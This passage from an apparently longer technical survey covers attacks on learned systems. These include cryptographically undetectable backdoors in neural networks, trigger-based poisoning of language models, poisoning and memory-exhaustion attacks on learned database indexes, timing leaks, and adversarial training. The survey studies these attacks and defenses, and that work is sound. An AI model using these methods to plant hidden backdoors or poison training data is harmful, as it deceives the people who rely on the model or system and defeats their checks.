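An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and fits only the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer chooses the gᵢ so that they look normally distributed, but the dot product of each gᵢ with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classifier's answer. Detecting this would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and use them as the basis for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

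If these assumptions hold, inspecting such a network can't establish that it has no backdoor, since the backdoored version will nearly always pass any efficient test that the honest version passes. Even if someone invented a training method that produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest trainer could supply one that no efficient test could distinguish from them, but that had an adversarial example next to every input. A backdoor would be harder to hide in a short hand-written rule, where a reader can ask what each number is for, than in a neural network, where thousands of random-looking numbers are normal.

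### Extending the result to deeper networks

The white-box constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer. For the construction based on lattices, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find changes that work at least as well as those found with it. That backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer no advantage over other attackers.

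Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a stronger backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The backdoored weights have almost the same distribution as weights without a backdoor, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help anyone tell them apart. The trainer holds a secret that makes it possible to change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which is the kind of insensitivity that Jacobsen and colleagues studied. Anyone without the secret would again have to solve hard lattice problems to find such pairs of inputs.

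Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted backdoors in standard image classifiers, including vision transformers (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data. It shows that the backdoored network is hard to distinguish from a clean network with random noise added to its weights, but it doesn't show the same for the original network without noise. Accuracy on clean images also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might become suspicious.

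### Limits on what data contributors can hide

These cryptographic results don't apply to an attacker who can only contribute training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted entirely through the labels of poisoned examples can't be both easy to plant and hard to reconstruct. If a model can learn to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training to get a trigger detector. The attacker can't use this method to plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

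Kaneko tested this on language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than chance.

The defender's difficulty is getting the labelled examples. Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. The search worked when a trigger was a few strings that had to appear together, but usually failed when it was ten strings. The proof also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has optimised, since those can carry information beyond their labels.

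### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because those are all that the white-box backdoors change. Training the network further might not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it.

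Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a different approach, in which the defender corrects errors without knowing which inputs cause them. They compare it to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Suppose a program that adds numbers on a fixed cycle, like hours on a clock, is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of u almost always gives the correct sum.

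The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true answers are close to a linear function of the input. To check a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with it and that each look like an ordinary input. The defender uses the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, repeats this with many pairs, and takes the median. An attacker can defeat averaging over noisy copies of an input by corrupting every answer near it, but can't corrupt the answers to many ordinary inputs without visibly lowering the model's accuracy.

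This protection reduces precision. In the basic version, the error of a model with 100 input values can be at most 1/2,000 of the error the defender will accept. The defender must also know that the true answers are nearly linear. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have similar methods for polynomials and for functions such as shallow decision trees, but nobody has a comparably simple description of how malware differs from ordinary software. Where such a description exists, the defender could also discard the suspect model and fit a simple rule from scratch. For a linear function, this needs at least about as many labelled examples as there are input values, while the basic method needs none.

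## Learned data structures compared with fixed ones

The case against learning depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Databases allow a direct comparison because several of their components have both a conventional and a learned version for the same job. Researchers can therefore study what an attacker gains when learning replaces the fixed method.

Most of these components aren't classifiers. A learned index, for example, predicts a number, and a wrong prediction slows the database but doesn't make its answers wrong. The attacker therefore looks for cases that make the database use a lot of time or memory, or that reveal something about other users.

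### Finding a record with a B-tree

A database index finds the record for a key, such as a customer number. It is usually a B-tree, which keeps the keys sorted. Its top node divides the keys into ranges, each node below divides one of those ranges further, and the lowest nodes point to the records. A lookup starts at the top and follows the link for the range that contains the key.

A B-tree splits any node that becomes too full, and keeps all its lowest nodes at the same depth. With 100 links per node, a lookup among 100 million keys follows four links, and a lookup among 10 billion follows five. The number of steps grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of keys. This worst-case guarantee holds for any set of keys, whoever chose them, because the tree uses only the order of the keys and ignores the distances between them.

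### Predicting the position instead

A B-tree also gains nothing when the keys are regular. If they are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to a million, a key's position is simply the key divided by 10, and no search is necessary. In 2018, Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed an index that learns such patterns. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, explain the design. The records sit in sorted order, and the index fits a function to predict the position of a key k:

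position of k = n · P(X ≤ k)

Here P(X ≤ k) is the share of stored keys that are no larger than k, known as the cumulative distribution function.

A single formula rarely fits a whole database, so the design has two stages. A neural network uses the key to select one of thousands of linear functions, each fitted to an equal share of the keys. That function predicts the position, and a search nearby corrects any error. A linear function takes only a few numbers to store, so the learned index can be about ten times smaller than a B-tree. It has also been faster in tests that add no new keys. The saving comes from regularity in the data, as in the two-part code for emails.

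### How five new keys spoil the fit

Suppose an index holds the keys 10, 20, 30 and so on to 100, in positions 1 to 10. The line "position = key/10" predicts every position exactly. An attacker then inserts 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Key 20 moves from position 2 to 7, and every larger key also moves up by five. Positions now rise by one per unit between keys 10 and 15 but by one per ten units from 20 onwards, so no straight line fits well.

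The smallest mean squared error that a line can achieve is

Var(position) − Cov(key, position)² / Var(key)

For the 15 keys, the smallest mean squared error a line can achieve is 18.67 − 126.67²/942.67 ≈ 1.65. The line that achieves it is approximately position = 0.134 · key + 2.49.

| Key | Position before | Prediction before | Position after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.8 |
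| 20 | 2 | 2.0 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 15 | 15.9 |

In ordinary regression, a false data point pulls the fitted line towards itself but leaves the other points where they were. When a model predicts each key's position in a sorted list, an inserted key also shifts the correct position of every larger key. Binary search doesn't have this problem. It repeatedly halves the list, so it needs at most four comparisons for either the original ten keys or all fifteen.

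### Poisoning a learned index

Kornaropoulos and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. Their attacker knows all legitimate keys and can add up to 20% more before the index is trained. The new keys must lie between the smallest and largest legitimate ones, because a defender could easily remove outliers. The attacker tries the two ends of every gap between keys, inserts the key that raises the error most, and repeats. The inserted keys tend to fill regions that are already dense, which makes the distribution less straight and the inserted keys hard to recognise.

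The table gives the largest measured increases in mean squared error for the whole index and for one of its linear functions. The real data were salaries of county employees in Miami and the latitudes of schools around the world.

| Legitimate keys | Increase for the whole index | Largest increase for one linear function |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly distributed | up to 150 times | up to 1,000 times |
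| Log-normal (many small keys, a few very large) | up to 300 times | up to 3,000 times |
| Real data | 4 to 24 times | up to 70 times (salaries) |

These figures measure squared errors, not lookup times, so the slowdown is smaller than they suggest. If the squared error grows 300 times, predictions are about 17 times further off. A local search that doubles its distance from the predicted position until it passes the key, and then narrows the range by halving, needs only about four more doublings and four more halvings. The ratio also depends on the initial fit. In the example with ten keys, the increase was infinite because the error started at zero, yet every prediction was off by less than three positions. A single line fits normally distributed keys poorly even without an attack, and when Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked one, the error rose at most eightfold.

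Adding 10% more keys to the salary data tripled the average distance between predicted and actual positions. With binary search, 10% more keys add on average less than a fifth of a comparison. Lookup times on the original learned index couldn't be measured because its optimised code wasn't public.

Defending a learned index may remove the speed or memory advantage it was built for. A more flexible function would be harder to distort, but slower or larger. An existing defence for regression discards the points that fit worst, but it would have to recalculate every key's position after each removal. It would probably also discard many legitimate keys, since the attacker's keys lie right beside them.

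### How much damage poisoning can do

Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, proved that the most damaging single key an attacker can insert is always next to a legitimate one. As the inserted key moves across a gap between legitimate keys, the error never rises and then falls, so it is largest at one end of the gap. This confirms that the attack by Kornaropoulos and colleagues is the best possible when the attacker adds one key.

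When an attacker inserts several keys, choosing the best one at each step can miss the most damaging combination. For the legitimate keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the step-by-step attack inserts 12 and then 10, but inserting 37 and 38 does more damage. The difference is usually small. Sato and colleagues derived an upper limit on the error that any attack with a given number of keys can cause. Across 3,000 test cases, this limit was on average 3% above the error the step-by-step attack caused, and never more than 25% above it.

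A linear function therefore also has a worst-case guarantee, but a weaker one than a B-tree's. The defender has to calculate it for a particular set of keys and number of insertions, and it limits the squared error, not the lookup time. Sato and colleagues found that adding 20% more keys made lookups up to 1.6 times slower.

A complete index can resist poisoning better than a single linear function. ALEX is a learned index that arranges many linear functions in a tree and changes the tree as new keys arrive. In *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, Jue (2026) poisoned four datasets by adding up to 20% more keys, then built ALEX indexes from them. Lookups took between 0.855 and 1.029 times as long as without poisoning, so the worst slowdown was about 3%, and Jue attributes most of the variation to measurement noise. ALEX therefore seems to be a poor target for an attacker who can only poison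 the data before the index is built.

### Crashing an index while it is running

An attacker who can keep inserting keys has more options. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make ALEX use up all of its machine's memory.

A node in ALEX has an array of pointers to its child nodes and a linear function that maps a key to a position in that array. Several neighbouring pointers may lead to the same child. When that child becomes too full, ALEX splits its key range in half between two new nodes and gives each node half of the pointers. If four pointers lead to a child, it can split into two nodes with two pointers each, and either of those can split again into nodes with one each. To split a child that has only one pointer leading to it, ALEX first doubles the parent's array.

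The attacker picks a random point, inserts 10,000 closely spaced keys beside it, and then moves to a new random point. This forces the node covering each small range to split repeatedly, and each split then doubles the array of pointers. Ten doublings make the array 1,024 times as large, and nearly all the new pointers lead to nodes that receive no new keys. ALEX could reuse this space if it refitted the linear function in the node above, but its designers ruled that out because refitting takes a lot of computation. When the array reaches its maximum size, ALEX adds another level to the tree, and the same process can start there.

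Schuster and colleagues started with 10 million keys from each of two standard datasets. Ordinary insertions never needed much more than 10 GB of memory. The attack pushed memory use past 100 GB in about two minutes and crashed a server with 512 GB after 12 minutes on one dataset and 15 on the other. A machine with 16 GB crashed within 14 seconds. The attacker needed to know only the approximate range of the keys. A defender could block any user whose insertions cause many splits, but the attacker could insert keys more slowly or use several accounts.

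Jue also attacked ALEX while it was running, on a smaller scale, by inserting at most 200,000 keys. Lookups of the original keys became up to 2.8 times slower. Choosing keys at random often did as much damage in the end as choosing them with full knowledge of the index's structure. This makes the attack easy and suggests that ordinary growth could cause some of the same slowdown. Jue didn't run these tests on a B-tree, so they don't show how much of the slowdown comes from learning.

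The crash is the clearest case where the learned version is worse, because a B-tree can't grow exponentially whatever keys an attacker chooses. But not all fixed structures have such a guarantee. Schuster and colleagues cite work from 2003 showing that many common data structures are fast on average but have very slow cases that an attacker can trigger. Hash tables, which aren't learned, were vulnerable to such attacks. So whether a structure has a worst-case guarantee predicts this kind of failure better than whether it is learned.

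### A learned index with a worst-case guarantee

The PGM index combines learning with guarantees, and the attack that crashed ALEX wouldn't work on it. It covers the keys with as many straight segments as it needs to keep every prediction within a fixed distance of the true position. Further layers of segments are used to find the right segment in the layer below, so a lookup searches only a small range at each layer. The designers proved limits on the time needed to build the index, look up a key and insert one.

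However, the number of segments depends on the keys, which may belong to other users. Schuster and colleagues built PGM indexes from two equal-sized sets of keys, one forming a single broad cluster and the other forming 50 narrow ones. They added 100 keys belonging to an attacker, who could look up only those keys and time the responses. The table gives the average times in nanoseconds. The error limit is the furthest a prediction may be from the true position.

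| Index | One broad cluster | 50 narrow clusters |
|---|---|---|
| PGM, error limit 16 | 206.8 | 183.1 |
| PGM, error limit 128 | 270.8 | 219.0 |
| PGM, error limit 1,024 | 330.0 | 276.1 |
| B-tree | 185.2 | 185.5 |

An attacker can tell from the PGM times, but not from the B-tree times, which set of keys the other users have stored. With the two larger error limits, the PGM index needed three layers for the broad cluster and only two for the narrow ones. The attacker learns something about the overall distribution but no individual keys. The experiment tested only two very different distributions.

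B-trees also leak information. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2007 attack that recovers the keys in a B-tree by inserting new ones and detecting when a node splits. In their own first experiment, the B-tree's lookup times also differed by about 13 nanoseconds between the two sets of keys. They attributed the difference to the hardware, and it disappeared when they rebuilt the index in fresh memory between lookups.

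### What a learned optimiser reveals

A database can often answer a query in several ways, for example by combining tables in a different order, and the fastest may be thousands of times quicker than the slowest. The query optimiser chooses which one to use. BAO is a learned optimiser that switches features of a conventional optimiser on or off, and learns from recent queries which settings work best. Schuster and colleagues say Microsoft uses it in production.

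BAO may choose a better plan for a query it has recently run. An attacker can therefore submit a query, time it to work out which plan BAO chose, and infer whether someone else had already run it. Schuster and colleagues tested this on 167 complicated queries. For each one, they trained BAO 50 times on 100 random queries and another 50 times with the tested query replacing one of the 100.

For a quarter of the queries, an attacker who took one choice of plan as a sign that the query had been in the training data would be right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But on average, the attacker would make that guess in only 24% of the cases where the query had been in the training data. For another 22% of the queries, such guesses would be right at most 60% of the time. The attacker also needs a copy of the system and its data to practise on. When the researchers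 switched off BAO's learning, the time differences almost disappeared.

The leak is hard to remove because it comes from the feature that makes BAO useful. The database could delay every answer until a fixed time had passed, but users would then gain nothing from a faster plan. An attacker can poison BAO even more easily, by submitting the same query often enough to fill its training data, so that it learns nothing about anyone else's queries.

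### Older components that adapt to their inputs

Schuster and colleagues remark that computers had components that adapt to past inputs long before databases had neural networks. A cache keeps recently used data in fast memory. A branch predictor uses the past to predict which path a program will take next, so that the processor can start work early. Different programs often share these components. The researchers argue that these properties help explain why both caches and branch predictors have been the target of many timing attacks.

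A cache follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, but its contents depend on what other programs have done. The B-tree's small timing difference in the first PGM experiment probably had a similar cause. A system can therefore reveal information about its users without machine learning, as long as it adapts to all of them and they can observe the effect. Learning changes how many components do this.

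Schuster and colleagues examined nine kinds of learned system to see how widely the problem applies. Eight were shared between users, and learning added opportunities for poisoning and timing attacks in all eight. Learning didn't always help an attacker who only submits difficult inputs. For instance, anyone can overload a job scheduler with large jobs, whether or not it is learned. Learning added the least risk to memory management within a single program, where no untrusted user shares the component.

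### The learned Bloom filter

The learned Bloom filter is the closest of these structures to an ordinary learned classifier, because it contains one. A conventional Bloom filter records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. It starts with m bits, all set to 0, and uses k hash functions, each of which turns any input into a number that looks random. For each item in the set, the hash functions select k bits, and the filter sets them to 1. To check an item, the filter looks up the k bits that the hash functions select for it and answers "yes" if all of them are 1.

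An item in the set always gets a "yes". An item outside it gets one by mistake if other items happen to have set all its bits. With n items in the set, the probability of such a false positive is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ

For example, 2 megabytes of memory can hold 1.7 million web addresses with a false positive rate of about 1%, if k is 7.

A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of a conventional Bloom filter. The classifier estimates the probability that an item is in the set, and if the estimate is above a threshold, the learned filter immediately returns "yes". Otherwise, it checks the conventional filter, a smaller backup that holds all the members the classifier missed. If the members have something in common, as malicious web addresses often do, the combination can have fewer false positives than a conventional filter alone that uses the same amount of memory. The games company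 Roblox has used learned Bloom filters to cut the cost of some database queries by 25%.

The backup guarantees that no member of the set gets a "no", however bad the classifier is. It cannot correct the classifier's false positives, because those items never reach it. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes earlier attacks that exploit this. An attacker submits items until one gets a false "yes", then makes small changes to it to produce more false positives. An attacker who knows how the classifier works can change the features it relies on, for example by removing the "s" from "https" in a harmless web address.

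The harm a false positive does depends on what the filter is for. If the set lists malicious addresses, a false positive blocks a harmless website. If it lists trusted email senders, a false positive lets spam through, and the guarantee against false negatives protects against the less dangerous error. In a database, a false positive causes a needless disk search. Attacks that produce many false positives can make lookups up to eight times slower in the widely used RocksDB system, even though its Bloom filters are conventional rather than learned.

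### Restoring the guarantee

Almashaqbeh and colleagues designed two learned Bloom filters that limit false positives even when an attacker chooses every query. In both, the classifier no longer accepts items by itself. It sorts them into two groups, each with its own conventional filter, and an item must pass its group's filter to be accepted. In the simpler design, the filter scrambles each item with a secret key before looking it up, so an attacker can't predict which bits an item will use. A new item chosen by the attacker is then hardly more likely to cause a false positive than a random item sent to the same conventional filter.

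The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, that the keys stay secret, that the set stays fixed after construction, and that the attacker's computing time is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. It assumes nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker poisons the classifier's training data. The security comes entirely from the conventional filters and their keys, and the classifier only helps save memory.

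Whether it saves memory depends on the traffic. Almashaqbeh and colleagues modelled the simpler design with 2 megabytes of memory, half of it for the classifier, and compared it with a conventional filter of the same size that uses a secret key. The learned version had fewer false positives only when attackers sent less than about half of the queries. Attackers gain nothing from the classifier's mistakes, but the classifier takes up memory that the conventional filters could have used to reduce errors.

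A fixed structure's guarantee also depends on how we define the attack. In the basic test, the attacker must always name an item that might be a false positive. A harder test lets the attacker decline and scores only the guesses made. Suppose a filter occasionally enters a state in which it answers "yes" to everything. An attacker who must always guess will rarely benefit, but one who can recognise this state and wait for it will win every time. Tirmazi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*, proved that standard Bloom filters protected by a keyed random-looking function fail the harder test in all practical cases. The second design by Almashaqbeh and colleagues passes it by using tables of short keyed fingerprints instead of shared bits.

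### Classifiers with no fixed counterpart

These comparisons support the claim that a fixed method can be safer, but they come from tasks that suit fixed methods unusually well. The correct position of a key follows from the list of keys, and membership of a set follows from the set. A programmer can therefore write a method that is always right, or has a known error rate, and prove how much time or memory it needs. Nobody can define a malicious file or a picture of a cat that precisely. Hand-written rules for recognizing them also make mistakes, and may make more than learned ones, as the early intrusion detectors did.

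An index can also check its own predictions quickly. It looks at the key stored in the predicted position and searches nearby if it's the wrong one, so even a badly poisoned index eventually returns the right record. A malware filter has no such check, because checking would require solving the original problem of deciding whether the file is malicious. An error that would delay an index lookup by a few hundred nanoseconds can let an attack through a malware filter, so the modest slowdowns that Jue and Sato and colleagues measured don't show that poisoning a classifier is equally harmless.

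The causes of the attacks do carry over to classifiers. ALEX was vulnerable because its designers accepted a very bad worst case in return for good average performance, and training a classifier to minimise average loss makes a similar trade. The PGM index and BAO leaked information because they adapted to data from several users, as a spam filter does when it is trained on its customers' email.

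A backup like the one in a learned Bloom filter would only partly protect a malware filter. The malware filter could keep an exact list of known malicious files and block anything on it, whatever its classifier outputs. Poisoning the classifier could not remove this guarantee. The field of algorithms with predictions is also based on combining a learned prediction with a fixed method that limits the damage from wrong predictions. But the list's guarantee covers only files already on it, and an attacker can get around it by changing a single byte. The filter then depends on the classifier for exactly the files that an attacker has altered to avoid detection.

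## Attempts to remove the blind spots and their cost

Where no fixed method works, a defender needs a classifier that is harder to fool. Researchers have tried training on inputs altered to fool the classifier, adding data, enlarging the network, rejecting unusual inputs, and proving that small changes to an input can't change the classifier's answer. Each method addresses only some kinds of blind spot, and most reduce accuracy or need much more computation.

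### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training deals with errors close to ordinary inputs, including those that come from fragile patterns. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an attacker has made the most harmful change to each example that the budget allows:

min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

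Here θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the change to the input. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this min-max problem to describe both attack and defense, with the attacker solving the inner maximization over δ and the trainer solving the outer minimization over θ. If the loss on an example is small even for the worst allowed δ, no allowed change can fool the network on that example.

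Nobody can find the worst δ exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts from a random change and repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of the loss))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" trims any change larger than ε. A leading recipe for CIFAR-10 takes ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. The trainer then updates the weights once and attacks the next batch of images from scratch, because the updated network has different weak points. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

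The approximation could miss worse changes, in which case the network would only seem robust. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended at many different altered images, all with similar losses and no outliers. The team conjectured that a network trained against this attack would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They reported 46% accuracy under attack, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published networks with AutoAttack, lists 44%.

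Later networks are much better. The table gives results from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues). The CIFAR-10 figures are from April 2026, and the others come from its published collection of networks. All budgets are in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
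| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, highest listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest listed (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Even with the best network listed for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, an attacker can still turn a right answer into a wrong one for about a fifth of the test images. The newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, so either progress on this benchmark has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting to it.

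### The loss of clean accuracy

The robust network in the ImageNet rows has a newer and much larger design than the ordinary one, which may be why robustness appears not to reduce accuracy there. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made a fairer comparison by matching 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On unaltered images, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For networks made robust to the weaker ℓ₂ attacks on CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.5), the gap was 3.5 points. About half of the matches were approximate. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap shrank to 14 points and the others changed little.

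These averages include many older networks, and the newest ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, so the robust ones make about 13 times as many errors on unattacked images. Some of that difference comes from network design, because researchers don't usually make the most accurate ordinary classifiers robust.

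A defender can recover some accuracy by running a robust network and an ordinary one together and mixing their outputs. One such pair on RobustBench has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is four points lower than that of the best single network, and the defender has to run both networks on every image.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at handling changes the training attack never makes. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, and fog is an unfavourable case, but an attacker can choose such cases, as Zhang and colleagues did with grey backgrounds. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of nine attacks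 at 20 strengths on 16 networks. When the attacker could pick the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy under attack was lower than random guessing would give.

### Why robustness needs more examples

An adversarially trained network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues trained a network that classified almost all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, even under attack (*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, 2018). It also classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower than on attacked training images.

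They explained the gap with a simple model. Suppose, for example, that each input has 10,000 coordinates. In one class, each coordinate averages either 1 or −1, in a fixed pattern, and the other class has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner sees a single example from the first class and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier.

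These weights are mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so their combined effect largely cancels out. The classifier typically misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. Suppose an attacker changes each coordinate by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. These changes add up, as in any linear classifier, and both the noise and the signal in the weights increase their effect. Accuracy falls to about 19%. If the learner averages four examples instead, the noise in the weights is half as large, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 99.6%.

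Schmidt and colleagues proved how this grows with the number of coordinates, d. They increased the noise along with d so that one example was always just enough for 99% clean accuracy. To withstand an attack of size ε, the learner then needs at least on the order of

ε²√d / log d

examples, and simple averaging succeeds with about ε²√d. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm, so a better training method can't avoid it. With 100 times as many coordinates, the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples.

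The limit depends on the data. If every coordinate is 1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1. It then needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. A programmer can write this rounding rule by hand, and it works on every such input. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network gave close to the best robustness then known for changes of up to 0.1. Rounding wouldn't work on photographs, where intermediate shades carry much of the information.

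### Smoothness and the size of the network

Robustness also seems to require larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network big enough to classify ordinary images was often too small to withstand attacks, probably because a robust network needs a more complicated boundary that stays far enough from every training image.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a related result about smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a low constant means that small alterations have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples with d coordinates each, including the noise in their labels. For a broad class of data distributions, its Lipschitz constant is then at least on the order of

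√(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a network with 50,000 parameters can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant must be at least 55. With 1.5 million parameters the minimum falls to 10, and with 154 million it falls to 1. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

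*Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a version of this law that covers the losses commonly used for classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that for more general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The law gives only a minimum, so it doesn't imply that a large network will be smooth. Ordinary training gives large networks no robust accuracy.

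### How far scale has helped

Because CIFAR-10 is so small, developers now generate more training images with image models. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leading network on 300 million synthetic images, using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. To plan this, they first trained many smaller networks and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and some of them depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. Increasing both at about the same rate worked best. For the same amount of computing, a network scaled this way, with 79 million parameters and more training images, beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters.

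The term E doesn't shrink, which limits robust accuracy to about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times what they used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

The team suspected that the predicted ceiling on robust accuracy came from the images, because an attack on a robust network sometimes changes what a picture shows. Three members looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, the three averaged an estimated 90.5% on the full set, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. Removing those raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate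 to 96.5%.

Three researchers are a small sample, and they knew what they were testing. Still, the result suggests that when the attacked network is already robust, changes of 8/255 alter the class more often than their small size would lead one to expect. It also means that RobustBench somewhat understates how robust the best networks are. Even on the corrected set, the network scored 17 points below people.

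Most large image models have had no adversarial training, so their results show the effect of scale alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of them, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks included coloured masks over the picture, pasted objects, blur and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13. On that trend, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower the success rate no more than a single tenfold increase in model size. The two effects are hard to separate, because larger models usually also had more data. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images.

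None of these attacks used the model's gradient or searched for its worst error, so the study measures how well scale helps models handle unfamiliar inputs. It provides little evidence about errors on inputs very close to ordinary ones. People got over 93% of the masked images right at every level of difficulty, while most of the models tested alongside them began to fail at the easiest level.

### Rejecting unusual inputs

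If a classifier can't be right about unfamiliar inputs, it could refuse to answer. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, argue that refusal is essential for tasks such as controlling access to a building, where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. However, it is difficult to recognise which inputs to refuse.

The simplest way to detect unfamiliar images is to check the classifier's confidence, but this isn't reliable. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real images that they classify correctly, but can be over 90% confident about meaningless images. A threshold of 90% would reject most real images and accept these meaningless ones.

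Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate p(x), the probability density of ordinary inputs, and reject any input where it is low. This can fail badly on simple images. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on grey. Grey is the most likely value for every pixel, so the image with the highest density is plain grey. A typical image has a density about e¹⁵³⁶ times lower. The plain grey image almost never occurs, because there are vastly more typical images, but a density test would accept it as more normal than any real example.

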